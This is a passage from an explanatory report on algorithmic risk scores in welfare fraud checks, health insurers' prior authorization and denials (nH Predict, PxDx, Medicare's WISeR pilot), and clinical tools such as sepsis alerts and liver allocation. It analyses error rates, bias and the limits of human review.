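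The city's own evaluation found that the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than picking people at random. If a check of 100 random recipients would have found 10 who had broken a rule, a check of 100 chosen by the model would have found 15, and the city would have investigated 85 people who had broken no rule. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing".

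Denmark uses algorithms on a much larger scale. Udbetaling Danmark, the agency that pays most benefits there, uses about 60 of them to look for fraud, according to Fortune (2024). *Coded Injustice*, by Amnesty International (2024), examined four. One, called Really Single, looks for people who claim as single but may have a partner, and uses "atypical" living arrangements as a sign. Another, Model Abroad, prioritizes people with strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area for investigation. Amnesty reports that 90% of the cases opened using one model were not fraud.

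As the earlier base-rate arithmetic showed, a model can select much better than chance even when 90% of its flags are false alarms. The agency still investigates nine honest people for every fraudulent one. That may be justified if it only asks them for a document, but is much harder to justify if it visits their homes.

The UK uses its model more narrowly, to score requests for advances on Universal Credit, which support people until their first regular payment. After the Department for Work and Pensions began accepting these requests online, fraudsters made a suspected 100,000 false claims in 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. The department introduced the model in 2021 along with other controls. An employee reviews the requests the model scores as riskiest and decides whether to pay.

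The savings from the Department for Work and Pensions' anti-fraud model for Universal Credit became public in 2026. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that over three years staff rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, which directly saved less than £5 million, or at most about £700 per rejection. The department says that the model is three times better at identifying fraud risk, and that the department's other controls prevented a much larger volume of fraud. It did not say whether the savings had covered the cost of the model.

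### Who gets picked

A model can find more fraud than random selection would and still burden some honest people much more than others. The clearest evidence comes from Sweden, where the Social Insurance Agency used a model to score parents who claimed an allowance for staying home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet obtained the results of 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of the people investigated, and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random.

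The random group gives a baseline for how often different people make mistakes. Women made no more mistakes than men, yet the model was over 1.5 times as likely to select women. People with a foreign background were about 2.5 times as likely to be selected as others. Among people who had made no mistakes, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be investigated, and those on below-median incomes were over three times as likely.

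The agency could point to a different measure, precision, which is how often the model is right about the people it selects. Precision was slightly higher for people with a foreign background than for people with a Swedish one. Both results can be true. Suppose a model selects 100 people from one group of 10,000 and finds mistakes by 40 of them, then selects 250 from another group of 10,000 and finds mistakes by 110. Its precision is higher in the second group, at 44% against 40%, but 140 people in that group were investigated despite having done nothing wrong, compared with 60 in the first.

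The agency's fairness check would have missed much of this. Its first step is to test whether a group's share of the people selected has doubled or halved compared with the random sample, or has moved by more than 30 percentage points. By Lighthouse's calculation, a model could select nearly four times as many women as men and still pass.

In Britain, the department's fairness analysis, published in July 2025, found that the Universal Credit model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals. Referred requests from the two groups were rejected at equivalent rates. The model also referred claimants aged 35 and over more often, although those referrals were less likely to be correct. The department concluded that the model was performing less well than expected and promised to retrain it.

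The department judged a referral correct if the reviewer rejected the request. This test is weak if reviewers share the model's assumptions or defer to its flags, because they will then confirm its mistakes. The result for older claimants suggests that reviewers didn't always defer. Equal rejection rates for UK and foreign nationals are harder to interpret, since reviewers may have been right about both groups or too suspicious of one. A separate check of a random sample of requests, by staff who don't know which ones the model flagged, would help settle the question.

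Age was the only legally protected characteristic for which the department could fully measure the model's effects. Amnesty told a parliamentary committee that the department may have created systems that nobody can test for discrimination. The department also withheld details from 17 fields of its public record on the model because it believes the details could help fraudsters. Computer Weekly quotes the campaign group Big Brother Watch, which wants the department to stop using any model with unexplained bias.

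Amsterdam struggled to fix this problem even though it was determined to. An early version of Smart Check, the model described at the start, wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. The developers reweighted the training data, and the gap shrank in tests. But when the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, the bias had reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, Lighthouse Reports found. The model also did not reduce investigations as the city had wanted, and officials abandoned it after the pilot.

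### The caseworker's final decision

Agencies answer these findings by pointing to human review. Britain's department says that "real people always make the final call". Sweden's agency did not dispute Lighthouse's figures, but argued that being wrongly selected is no disadvantage because a human investigator makes the decision.

This defence has some merit. A person whom the Universal Credit model flags by mistake can still get the advance if the reviewer approves it. If the reviewer checks only papers the department already holds, and does so within the hour, the applicant may never notice. The defence is strongest when the check is quick and payments continue, because a wrong flag then does almost no harm to an honest person.

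An investigation can harm people even if an official later clears them. In Rotterdam, some of the people selected only had to provide bank statements, but investigators visited others at home and reportedly sorted through their laundry and counted toothbrushes to see who lived there. A representative of Danish people with disabilities told Amnesty that constant reassessment "is eating you up" and that many members had depression as a result, according to Computer Weekly. *Automating Suspicion*, by Amnesty International (2026), lists stigma, severe distress, and delayed or refused benefits among the effects of this kind of profiling.

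The score can also shape what the investigator looks for. In Sweden, the applicants with the highest scores went automatically to a type of investigation reserved for suspected deliberate fraud. A parent who had entered the wrong day for a child's fever could therefore face an investigator who already had reason to suspect fraud. The Dutch reviewers were in a similar position, since they saw a high score but no explanation for it.

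Even perfect investigators would not make the outcome fair if the agency checks some groups more than others. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 claimants, and 200 in each have made the same small mistake on a form. If the agency investigates 10% of claimants in one neighbourhood and 30% in the other, choosing them at random, it will penalise about 20 people in the first and 60 in the second. Every penalty may be correct, but the difference comes from the choice of whom to check, which the caseworker did not make and can't reverse. That choice mattered a great deal in Rotterdam, where small errors led to reduced benefits, large repayment demands and even the end of a person's benefits.

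### The case for using them

Agencies have real losses to prevent. Suspected fraud in Universal Credit advances came to as much as £147 million in a year and a half, and some of that money could have supported people who needed it. After the department tightened its controls, its estimate of annual losses from advances fell to between £20 million and £85 million in 2021-22, and to no more than £60 million in 2024-25. The model contributed only a small part of the improvement, but it placed little burden on the people it didn't flag, whereas previously everyone who wanted an advance had to attend a meeting in person.

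Estimates of fraud need the same scrutiny as the models they help justify. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency says that it wrongly pays out SEK 1.3 billion (€113 million) a year in the parental allowance, and that SEK 800 million of this is fraud. It got the second figure by counting any application with two or more wrong days as intentional, without investigating the parents' intentions. Under that rule, almost a quarter of the applications with mistakes count as fraud. With a cut-off of four days, the share falls to about 6%. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 cases of suspected fraud in this benefit and referred 1,686 to the police. Prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases the following year, and only 249 ended in a conviction or plea bargain. Some of the rest may have been fraud that prosecutors could not prove, so the true figure probably lies between the court results and the agency's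 estimate.

The better argument for these tools is that no agency can investigate everyone, and the caseworkers who would otherwise choose whom to investigate have prejudices too. Rotterdam's model used notes on people's appearance because the city's staff had written them. When an official picks files by instinct, there is often no record of why, so an auditor has little to test. Because the Swedish agency had a fixed model, a record of its choices and a random sample to compare them with, Sweden's supervisory authority could show that women were over-selected.

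An agency could instead choose people at random, as in that sample, so that honest people in every group faced the same chance of investigation. It would catch fewer people who broke the rules, but how many fewer depends on the model. In the example based on Rotterdam's figures, switching to random checks would reduce the number found from 15 to 10 for every 100 investigations. Losing a third of the cases might be reasonable if it ended the use of gender and language as grounds for suspicion. Random checks would be harder to justify if the model really was three times as good as chance, because they would miss two of every three cases it could find.

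Amnesty's 2026 report calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security, policing and migration. Its main objection is that a profile selects people for resembling past offenders rather than for anything they have done. Under such a ban, an agency could still act on concrete evidence, such as a payslip from a job the claimant never declared. The ban would rule out the models in Rotterdam and Sweden, but it would not be enough to prevent another Robodebt, which began with a discrepancy in each person's own records and went wrong because nobody was required to find out what the discrepancy meant.

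## Insurers' refusals to pay for treatment and claims

Welfare agencies mostly dispute money they have already paid or are about to pay. A health insurer can refuse to cover a treatment before the patient has had it, and a patient who can't afford the bill then goes without. Insurers do this through prior authorization, which Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes as a requirement that patients or their medical team get the insurer's approval before certain procedures, tests and prescriptions.

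Insurers also refuse to pay bills after treatment. According to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*, insurers selling plans on HealthCare.gov, the US federal marketplace, denied 19% of claims from providers in their networks and 37% of claims from providers outside them.

An insurer's software can read the notes that a clinic sends, compare them with the insurer's written criteria and approve the request if they meet all of them. It can also check the treatment code against the diagnosis code and flag combinations that the insurer doesn't cover. Or it can predict how much care a patient will need, and the insurer can then hold the clinic to that figure. Raza, Gerke and colleagues (2026) note in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* that faster review could get patients treated sooner, but they also point to reports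 that insurers have used algorithms to deny care inappropriately.

Software that can only approve requests is safer for patients than software that can also refuse them, because a wrong approval loses the insurer money, while a wrong refusal can harm the patient's health or use up their savings. Even with approve-only software, some patients get an answer within minutes while others must wait for a clinician.

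### nH Predict and the date the money stops

Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and people with disabilities. Members can stay in traditional Medicare, which the government runs, or join a Medicare Advantage plan from a private insurer. Medicare Advantage plans use prior authorization much more than traditional Medicare does.

Since at least 2019, UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, has used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient recovering from an illness or injury will need to stay in a nursing facility. In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued the company in the case now called *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*. According to Healthcare Dive, they allege that UnitedHealth pressed employees to treat the estimate as a cut-off date and refuse payment for any later care.

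Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in a fall in 2022. According to the lawsuit, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing facility after two and a half weeks, against his doctors' advice. His family then paid up to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

Even a good prediction can do harm if an insurer uses it to decide when to stop paying. Suppose the estimate for a patient is 17 days because half of all similar patients went home by then. The other half stayed longer, many of them presumably because they weren't ready to leave. If the insurer stops paying for everyone on day 17, it may stop too early for up to half of the patients, even though the estimate was exactly right about the group. Past stays are also only a proxy for medical need. If insurers used to send people home too soon, a model fitted to those stays will also predict dates that are too early.

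The plaintiffs also allege that managers set staff a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to an average instead of to each patient, an employee who allowed one patient five extra days would have had to cut five days from other patients' stays. Either way, an employee who noticed that a patient couldn't yet climb the stairs at home would have had a reason not to extend her stay.

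UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict for coverage decisions. It says it bases them on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit. Both accounts may be partly true, because a doctor can sign a refusal under the official criteria after starting from a date the algorithm supplied. Records of how often staff departed from the algorithm's estimate, and what happened to those who did, would be better evidence than a written policy.

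No court has yet ruled on whether that happened. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract continue. Georgetown Law's Litigation Tracker lists an order of 9 March 2026 on the plaintiffs' motion to make UnitedHealth hand over evidence, but the two sides were still in dispute over documents that summer. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), filed in August, the patients' lawyers seek the bids that UnitedHealth has submitted to the government for its plans since 2017. They want to calculate how much members overpaid for plans that promised a proper review of claims. On that theory, even members who never needed nursing care lost money, although each award might be small compared with a bill like the Lokkens'.

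UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. It filed an amended answer on 4 September, and the court issued another scheduling order on 18 September. The plaintiffs had not yet asked the court to let them represent other members in a class action.

### Why a 90% reversal rate is not an error rate

The plaintiffs say that patients who appealed against nH Predict refusals won more than 90% of the time. This figure covers only the people who appealed, so, like the success rate of appeals in George Eldridge's case, it doesn't measure how often refusals were wrong overall.

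Members appealed only 0.2% of denials in 2021, according to a KFF finding reported by Healthcare Dive. That rate comes from marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage, but I use it here as an illustration. At that rate, patients would appeal 200 of 100,000 refusals and win 180 of those appeals. Suppose that every successful appeal corrects an error and every failed one confirms a correct refusal. The insurer then made at least 180 errors, but the 99,800 refusals that nobody appealed could all have been right or all wrong, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

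A higher appeal rate narrows this range only slowly. Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review*, links to figures showing that Medicare Advantage plans refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed about one refusal in ten and won four in five of those appeals. By the same reasoning, the error rate was between 8% and 98%. The Hertel Report's *Prior Authorization Troubles Persist as WISeR Model Faces Scrutiny* describes a search of limited data by Archelle Georgiou, a former health care executive. She found that 7% of refusals led to an appeal and two-thirds of those appeals succeeded, which gives a range of about 5% to 98%.

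The people who appeal aren't a random sample of those refused. Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 requests, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 90 of the wrongly refused patients appeal, along with 10 of the other 9,000, and the appeal body decides every case correctly, patients will win 90% of appeals although the insurer's error rate is 10%. That pattern is plausible, because people with a strong case and a doctor willing to write a letter are more likely to appeal. But some patients with strong cases never do, such as a confused 91-year-old who badly needs the care but has no family nearby to help her appeal.

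A successful appeal doesn't always show that the first decision was careless. The clinic may have left out a scan and sent it only with the appeal, so the refusal could have been reasonable given the evidence the insurer had.

An insurer could measure its error rate by asking independent clinicians to re-examine a random sample of refusals without telling them which patients had appealed. A high reversal rate on appeal is a good reason to demand that check, since it means that reviewers usually disagreed with the refusals they re-examined. But it does little to deter insurers from refusing care. If patients appeal 0.2% of refusals and win 90% of those appeals, an insurer that refuses $100 million of care in claims of equal size will have to pay only $180,000 of it.

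### PxDx and refusals signed in batches

The lawyers in the Lokken case had already sued another insurer, Cigna, in July 2023 over a system called PxDx. It is a form of data matching that compares the code for a treatment with the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts it. If the codes don't match, a company doctor has to sign the refusal. The plaintiffs allege that doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and that they refused more than 300,000 payments in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

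Doctors allegedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of the 300,000 refusals, or about 100 hours in total. Five minutes on each file would have taken 25,000 hours. If the allegation is right, this was token review, meaning human review in name only, where the person lacks the time, information or power to change the outcome. A doctor can't read a medical history in 1.2 seconds, so they could have spotted a wrong refusal only by luck. The doctors' signatures may still have been useful to the company, because some state laws allow only clinicians to refuse claims on medical grounds.

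Cigna denies wrongdoing. It has described PxDx as simple sorting software, not AI, that speeds up payment for common and relatively cheap tests. It also says nobody goes without care because of PxDx, since the check comes after the treatment. This does make a denial less harmful, because the patient has already had the test and loses only its price. Reading each file would also add little if a certain pair of codes never qualifies for payment.

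The weakness in Cigna's argument is that a diagnosis code can omit relevant facts about the patient. A vitamin test may be routine for one patient but necessary for another who has bone disease, even if the clinic entered only "fatigue". The reviewing doctor is supposed to notice the difference. A refusal after treatment can also affect later care, because a patient who has to pay for one test may decline the next.

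### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare used to require prior authorization for very little. Ohio State University College of Medicine's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements* puts the share at less than 1% of 2023 spending on Part B, which covers doctors' services and outpatient care. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme, began piloting the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators, skin substitutes for wounds and a type of knee surgery for arthritis. CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031, and it could affect about 6.4 million people.

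In each state a private technology company reviews the requests, and CMS encourages it to use AI. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the steps. A clinic sends the patient's notes, test results and treatment history. The company should answer within three days, or two if waiting would seriously endanger the patient. A human clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal, which CMS calls a "non-affirmation". The clinic can resubmit a refused request as often as it likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician at the company. It can also treat the patient without asking first, but the company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays.

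The case for this kind of check is serious. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden*, opposes the pilot but acknowledges that traditional Medicare gives clinics a reason to provide more services by paying for each one. CMS points to past fraud involving skin substitutes and nerve stimulators, and to the pain, bleeding and infection that unnecessary procedures can cause. The USC Schaeffer Center says prior authorization could help patients avoid treatment they don't need, but also warns of delays to necessary care. A correct refusal can therefore benefit the person refused, which is rarely true when an agency stops someone's income.

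The argument is stronger for some of the 13 services than for others. Skin substitutes are one of the main examples of abuse, but they make up less than 1% of requests in Washington state, according to a Senate Finance Committee (2026) background paper that criticises the pilot. The great majority of patients facing delays sought treatment for chronic pain or incontinence.

### What the contractors earn

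The review companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves, up to 20% according to EFF, a digital rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot. Hanson (2026) reported in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the US Government Accountability Office found CMS calculates the payment from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". A company therefore earns nothing from a request it approves and Medicare then pays.

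CMS says other rules discourage improper refusals. Companies must pay to review resubmitted requests, receive only one payment per patient, and lose that payment if the patient wins an appeal. CMS also audits their decisions and can remove a company that is often wrong.

Whether these rules are enough depends on how many patients persist after a refusal. Suppose an injection costs Medicare $1,000, the company receives 20% of the savings, and a second review costs the company $50. The company earns $200 if it wrongly refuses the injection and the patient gives up, but loses $50 if the clinic resubmits the request and succeeds. Wrong refusals are therefore profitable on average unless clinics successfully resubmit at least 80% of these requests. Audits should reduce the profit, but EFF found in the pilot's reporting guide that low quality scores cut payments by only 5–10%, or $10 to $20 of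 the $200. Removal from the pilot would be a much greater threat, if companies expect CMS to carry it out.

The rule about appeals also protects fewer patients than it seems to. Patients can appeal only after Medicare denies a claim, and there is no claim until the clinic has provided the treatment. Patients who go without treatment because they can't risk the bill therefore have nothing to appeal, and the company keeps its share.

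None of this shows that a company has refused anyone's treatment for profit, and the clinicians who review refusals may have no personal stake in the outcome. But CMS could have avoided that suspicion by paying the companies the way it pays the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims. It covers the cost of those contractors' reviews and gives them no share of the savings. Ordinary insurers can't separate reviews from profit as easily, because they keep whatever they don't pay out.

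### How often each company refuses

The public figures are incomplete and partly contradictory. EFF says that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Terzo, also citing the records released through EFF's lawsuit, gives 5,944 refusals by two companies over the same period. Both figures are totals, not refusal rates. When Think Global Health asked two of the companies, Humata and Cohere, about their figures for its article *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, they referred the questions to CMS.

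The table takes its list of companies from WEDI (2025), a health data association, and its results from PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* and EFF. The last column gives the complaints in letters that CMS sent to four of the companies between January and March 2026. Hanson described the letters after their release in October.

| State | Company | Approvals and refusals | CMS's complaint |
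|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Cohere Health | Approved 62% at first submission, 84% after physician review | No letter released |
| Washington | Virtix Health | Refused more than it approved in the first three months | Blank or incomplete decision letters; "denial patterns that raise questions" |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Planned to approve everything until its software was ready | Online portal still closed after an extended deadline |
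| New Jersey | Genzeon | No public rate | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Arizona | Zyter | No public rate | No decision letters sent to clinics or patients |
| Oklahoma | Humata Health | No public rate | No letter released |

In Texas, physicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the first check had not approved, or 58%, so their review was substantive. The patients in these cases turned out to qualify, and the extra wait benefited neither them nor Medicare.

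Virtix told The Spokesman-Review that it uses AI only to approve requests, that a board-certified physician is involved in every refusal, and that a refusal can result from missing documents. Clinicians also had to review every refusal in Texas, but only about 16% of requests there remained unapproved after that review, compared with more than half in Washington. Local coverage rules, the mix of requests, the quality of the paperwork, the physicians or the software could explain some of the gap. Knowing that a clinician reviewed each refusal isn't enough to identify the cause, so someone would have to re-examine a sample of cases from both states.

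Ohio's plan also makes comparing refusal rates less informative. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software wasn't fully working or tested, and that because CMS would not postpone the start, "auto-affirming is the only path available". A low refusal rate in Ohio would have reflected the unfinished software as much as careful medical practice.

The companies that replied to CMS mostly blamed the rushed start. Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. Zyter, which had joined about a month after the others, said its problems were technical and hadn't affected clinical review.

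### Harm from refusal and harm from delay

A wrong refusal harms a patient who needed the treatment, but a delay also harms patients whose requests the company eventually approves, and in Texas these were the large majority. In April, Senator Maria Cantwell's office published figures from hospitals in Washington state in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*. Cantwell opposes the pilot, and the survey covered only 16 hospitals, but the differences are large. Procedures that had taken about two weeks to complete now took four to eight weeks to get approved. At the University of Washington's hospitals, an answer took 15 to 20 days on average, even for urgent requests. Hospitals said they increasingly scheduled patients by when approval arrived rather than by how badly they needed care.

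Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman from that state, suffered both kinds of harm. In February 2026 his doctor requested a steroid injection for his back. The request was refused on 4 March, at least three weeks later, and approved on 30 March after his doctor challenged the refusal. During the seven-week wait he couldn't drive or leave the house, and he and his wife cancelled an anniversary cruise. After the injection he could walk again.

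Checks that never lead to a refusal can also delay treatment. Tahir describes Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma who had received a spinal injection every quarter for several years. In February he drove two and a half hours to his clinic, learned that he now needed approval, and had to return about a month later.

By September, CMS had ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). The records that EFF obtained include one request that went unanswered for 83 days. Adding clinicians could shorten the queue, but asking the same number to study each file more closely would lengthen it. CMS could also treat a request as approved once the deadline passes. Medicare would then pay for some unnecessary procedures, but slow review would no longer keep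 patients in pain waiting past the deadline.

CMS has limited the danger by leaving out emergency care and services whose delay would pose a substantial risk. A planning document from June 2025 discussed adding some more urgent services, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. A 15-day wait for cancer treatment could let a tumour grow, which is a more serious harm than prolonged back pain.

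### Whether WISeR removes the right care

WISeR has reduced the use of the services it covers. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* describes the first study, by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, which compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months of 2026, steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% relative to the trend elsewhere, and other targeted services fell by about 20%. Services that CMS had considered for the pilot but left out showed no significant change, so prior authorization probably caused the drop.

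The reduction in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to about 9% in the second, while the reduction in the other services shrank only from 21% to 18%. In Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), Barnett suggests that doctors may be adapting quickly to the new system. Delay could also explain part of the pattern. If every injection took place two and a half weeks later, about a fifth of those due in the first quarter would move into the second, and use would then return to normal. Delay wouldn't explain the longer-lasting fall in the other services.

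Neprash says the study can't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, calls all the targeted services low-value but accepts that some patients might benefit from them. WISeR saved money and spared patients a needless spinal injection if the missing 15% of injections would have helped nobody, but it left people housebound if patients like Edgerly were among those who went without.

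Some of the fall may also be due to doctors who expected a refusal or wanted to avoid the paperwork and so never made a request, and no clinician reviews those cases.

In July 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a proposal to repeal the pilot. The temporary spending law that lets the pilot continue expires on 11 December, which gives its opponents in Congress another chance to stop it.

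### Home, motor and life insurance

Insurers outside health care use scores mainly to set prices and pick out suspicious claims. A driver wrongly scored as risky might pay £200 a year too much. She can get a quote elsewhere, although this won't help if every insurer buys its scores from the same supplier. A refund can make up her loss, so an occasional pricing mistake is much less serious than a refused operation.

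A fraud flag on a claim can do far more harm under some policies than others. Most people can wait for £300 for a stolen phone while the insurer investigates, but an honest family waiting for £300,000 after a house fire may spend months in temporary accommodation while still paying the mortgage. A delayed life insurance payment can do similar damage to a family that has just lost its main income.

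## Medical care and the patients a score fails to flag

A hospital that uses a score to decide who gets extra help usually sends nothing to the patients it passes over, whereas an insurer that refuses to cover treatment sends a letter, and the patient can contest the refusal. As in the welfare example, reviewing the flagged cases can't show who was wrongly left out.

### Spending as a stand-in for illness

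Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to choose who gets one. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used example of this software in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year. Health systems treated the result as a measure of need, because sicker people's care generally costs more. Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes, but one sees a specialist every month while the other has no car and misses most of her appointments. The second woman's bills are lower, so the algorithm gives her a lower score. That score can understate how much help she needs even if it predicts her bills accurately.

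This happened to Black patients on a large scale, although the algorithm did not use race. In the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Poverty, distrust of doctors and doctors' own prejudice could all contribute to that gap. At the score that qualified patients for the programme automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. But patients with the same score later had about the same costs regardless of race, so checking the algorithm's cost predictions would not have revealed the problem.

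The researchers then simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors had some power to correct the scores. Only the top 3% of patients qualified automatically, but the hospital also referred everyone above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who saw extra information and could suggest enrolling them. Nobody prompted doctors to consider patients below that level. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who eventually enrolled. Picking patients at random from each score level would have produced 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking the sickest patients at each level would have produced 26.9%, so the doctors could have done much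 better.

Changing the proxy had a larger effect. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the researchers trained the score to predict costs, and 26.7% when they trained it to predict flare-ups of chronic illness. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a score combining predicted health and predicted cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. Illness records are still a proxy, however. Diabetes appears in them only after a doctor diagnoses it, so someone with diabetes who never sees a doctor would still look healthy.

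After the study came out, New York's insurance and health regulators asked UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the algorithm, to investigate. The researchers and the manufacturer planned to add the correction to a future version. The study also gave later researchers a reason to examine what a model predicts as closely as its inputs.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

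In 2021 a University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong published an evaluation of that first model covering 38,455 hospital stays. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), and 12% of those involved sepsis. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (33%). Clinicians gave timely antibiotics anyway in all but 183 of the cases it caught.

In 2022, Epic released a revised model that hospitals can tune on their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions across 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. The revised model scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who did not 82–92% of the time, depending on the site, compared with 65–84% for the first model and 50% for guessing. When the threshold was set so that each model caught 60% of cases,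 13–26% of the revised model's flags were correct, about twice the share for the first.

The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Of every 100 sepsis patients there, the revised model would therefore flag about 42, miss 28 and have no usable score for 30. Some of those 30 were probably so ill on arrival that staff needed no alert.

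In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the revised model, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

### How false alerts hide true ones

The precision figures above count each patient once, but both models recalculate every patient's score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. Wong and colleagues found that staff using the revised model would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the same model's precision was 14.5% per hospital stay but only about 4% per prediction, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one.

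Suppose a nurse needs five minutes to check an alert. At 25 alerts per true case, she spends about two hours finding one patient with sepsis. If she dismissed every alert unread, she would be right 96% of the time, and most days nothing would happen to make her reconsider. The true alert looks like the other 24, so she is likely to dismiss it too, a problem clinicians call alert fatigue.

When staff ignore alerts, they can miss patients the model flagged. If the model flags 60% of patients with sepsis and staff respond to half the alerts, without being able to tell which are true, only 30% of patients with sepsis benefit. The hospital might lower the threshold so that the model flags 80%. But if the extra alerts lead staff to respond to only a third of all alerts, the share who benefit falls to 27%.

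Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for a patient for several hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more likely to be correct. They can also have a nurse check flagged patients at the bedside before calling a doctor. Neither measure helps a patient who never triggered an alert. Clinicians can still treat that patient for sepsis, and they often do, but a busy doctor may take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is safe.

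### Alerts that helped patients

In two emergency departments at UC San Diego, a model called COMPOSER alerts nurses to possible sepsis but makes no prediction for patients too unlike those in its training data. Aaron Boussina and colleagues reported in 2024 that the death rate among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points, or about a sixth, after the model was introduced. They compared periods before and after the launch rather than randomising patients, so other improvements in care could explain part of the fall.

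An earlier randomised trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland suggests that the response to an alert matters as much as the model. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues assigned emergency patients to ordinary care, either alone or with alerts from Epic's first model sent to the doctors and a pharmacist. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent more of the next four weeks alive and out of hospital. The same model had missed two-thirds of cases at Michigan, but it still helped some of the patients it flagged at MetroHealth because a pharmacist was there to act on the alert.

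### Who is offered a liver

The UK uses a score to decide who is offered many of the livers available for transplant. According to the British Liver Trust, a charity, the national scheme introduced in 2018 covers livers from donors who died of a brain injury, about half of all donor livers. For each liver, a computer predicts how much of the next five years each adult on the main waiting list would survive with that liver, and how much without a transplant. The difference is the patient's transplant benefit score, and the person with the highest score gets the offer.

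The five-year limit puts younger patients at a disadvantage. Suppose that, over the next five years (1,826 days), a 65-year-old would live 300 days without a transplant and a 30-year-old 900 days, while either could expect to live 1,600 days with one. The score is the difference, so the older patient gets 1,300 and the younger 700. The younger patient might gain 40 years, but the score doesn't include any gain after the fifth year.

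A patient group pointed this out in 2015, three years before the scheme began. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues write in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the developers had chosen five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available. The developers of the care-management algorithm also predicted what they had data on. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue that predicted survival with a transplant is so similar for most patients that the score mainly measures how soon someone would die without one.

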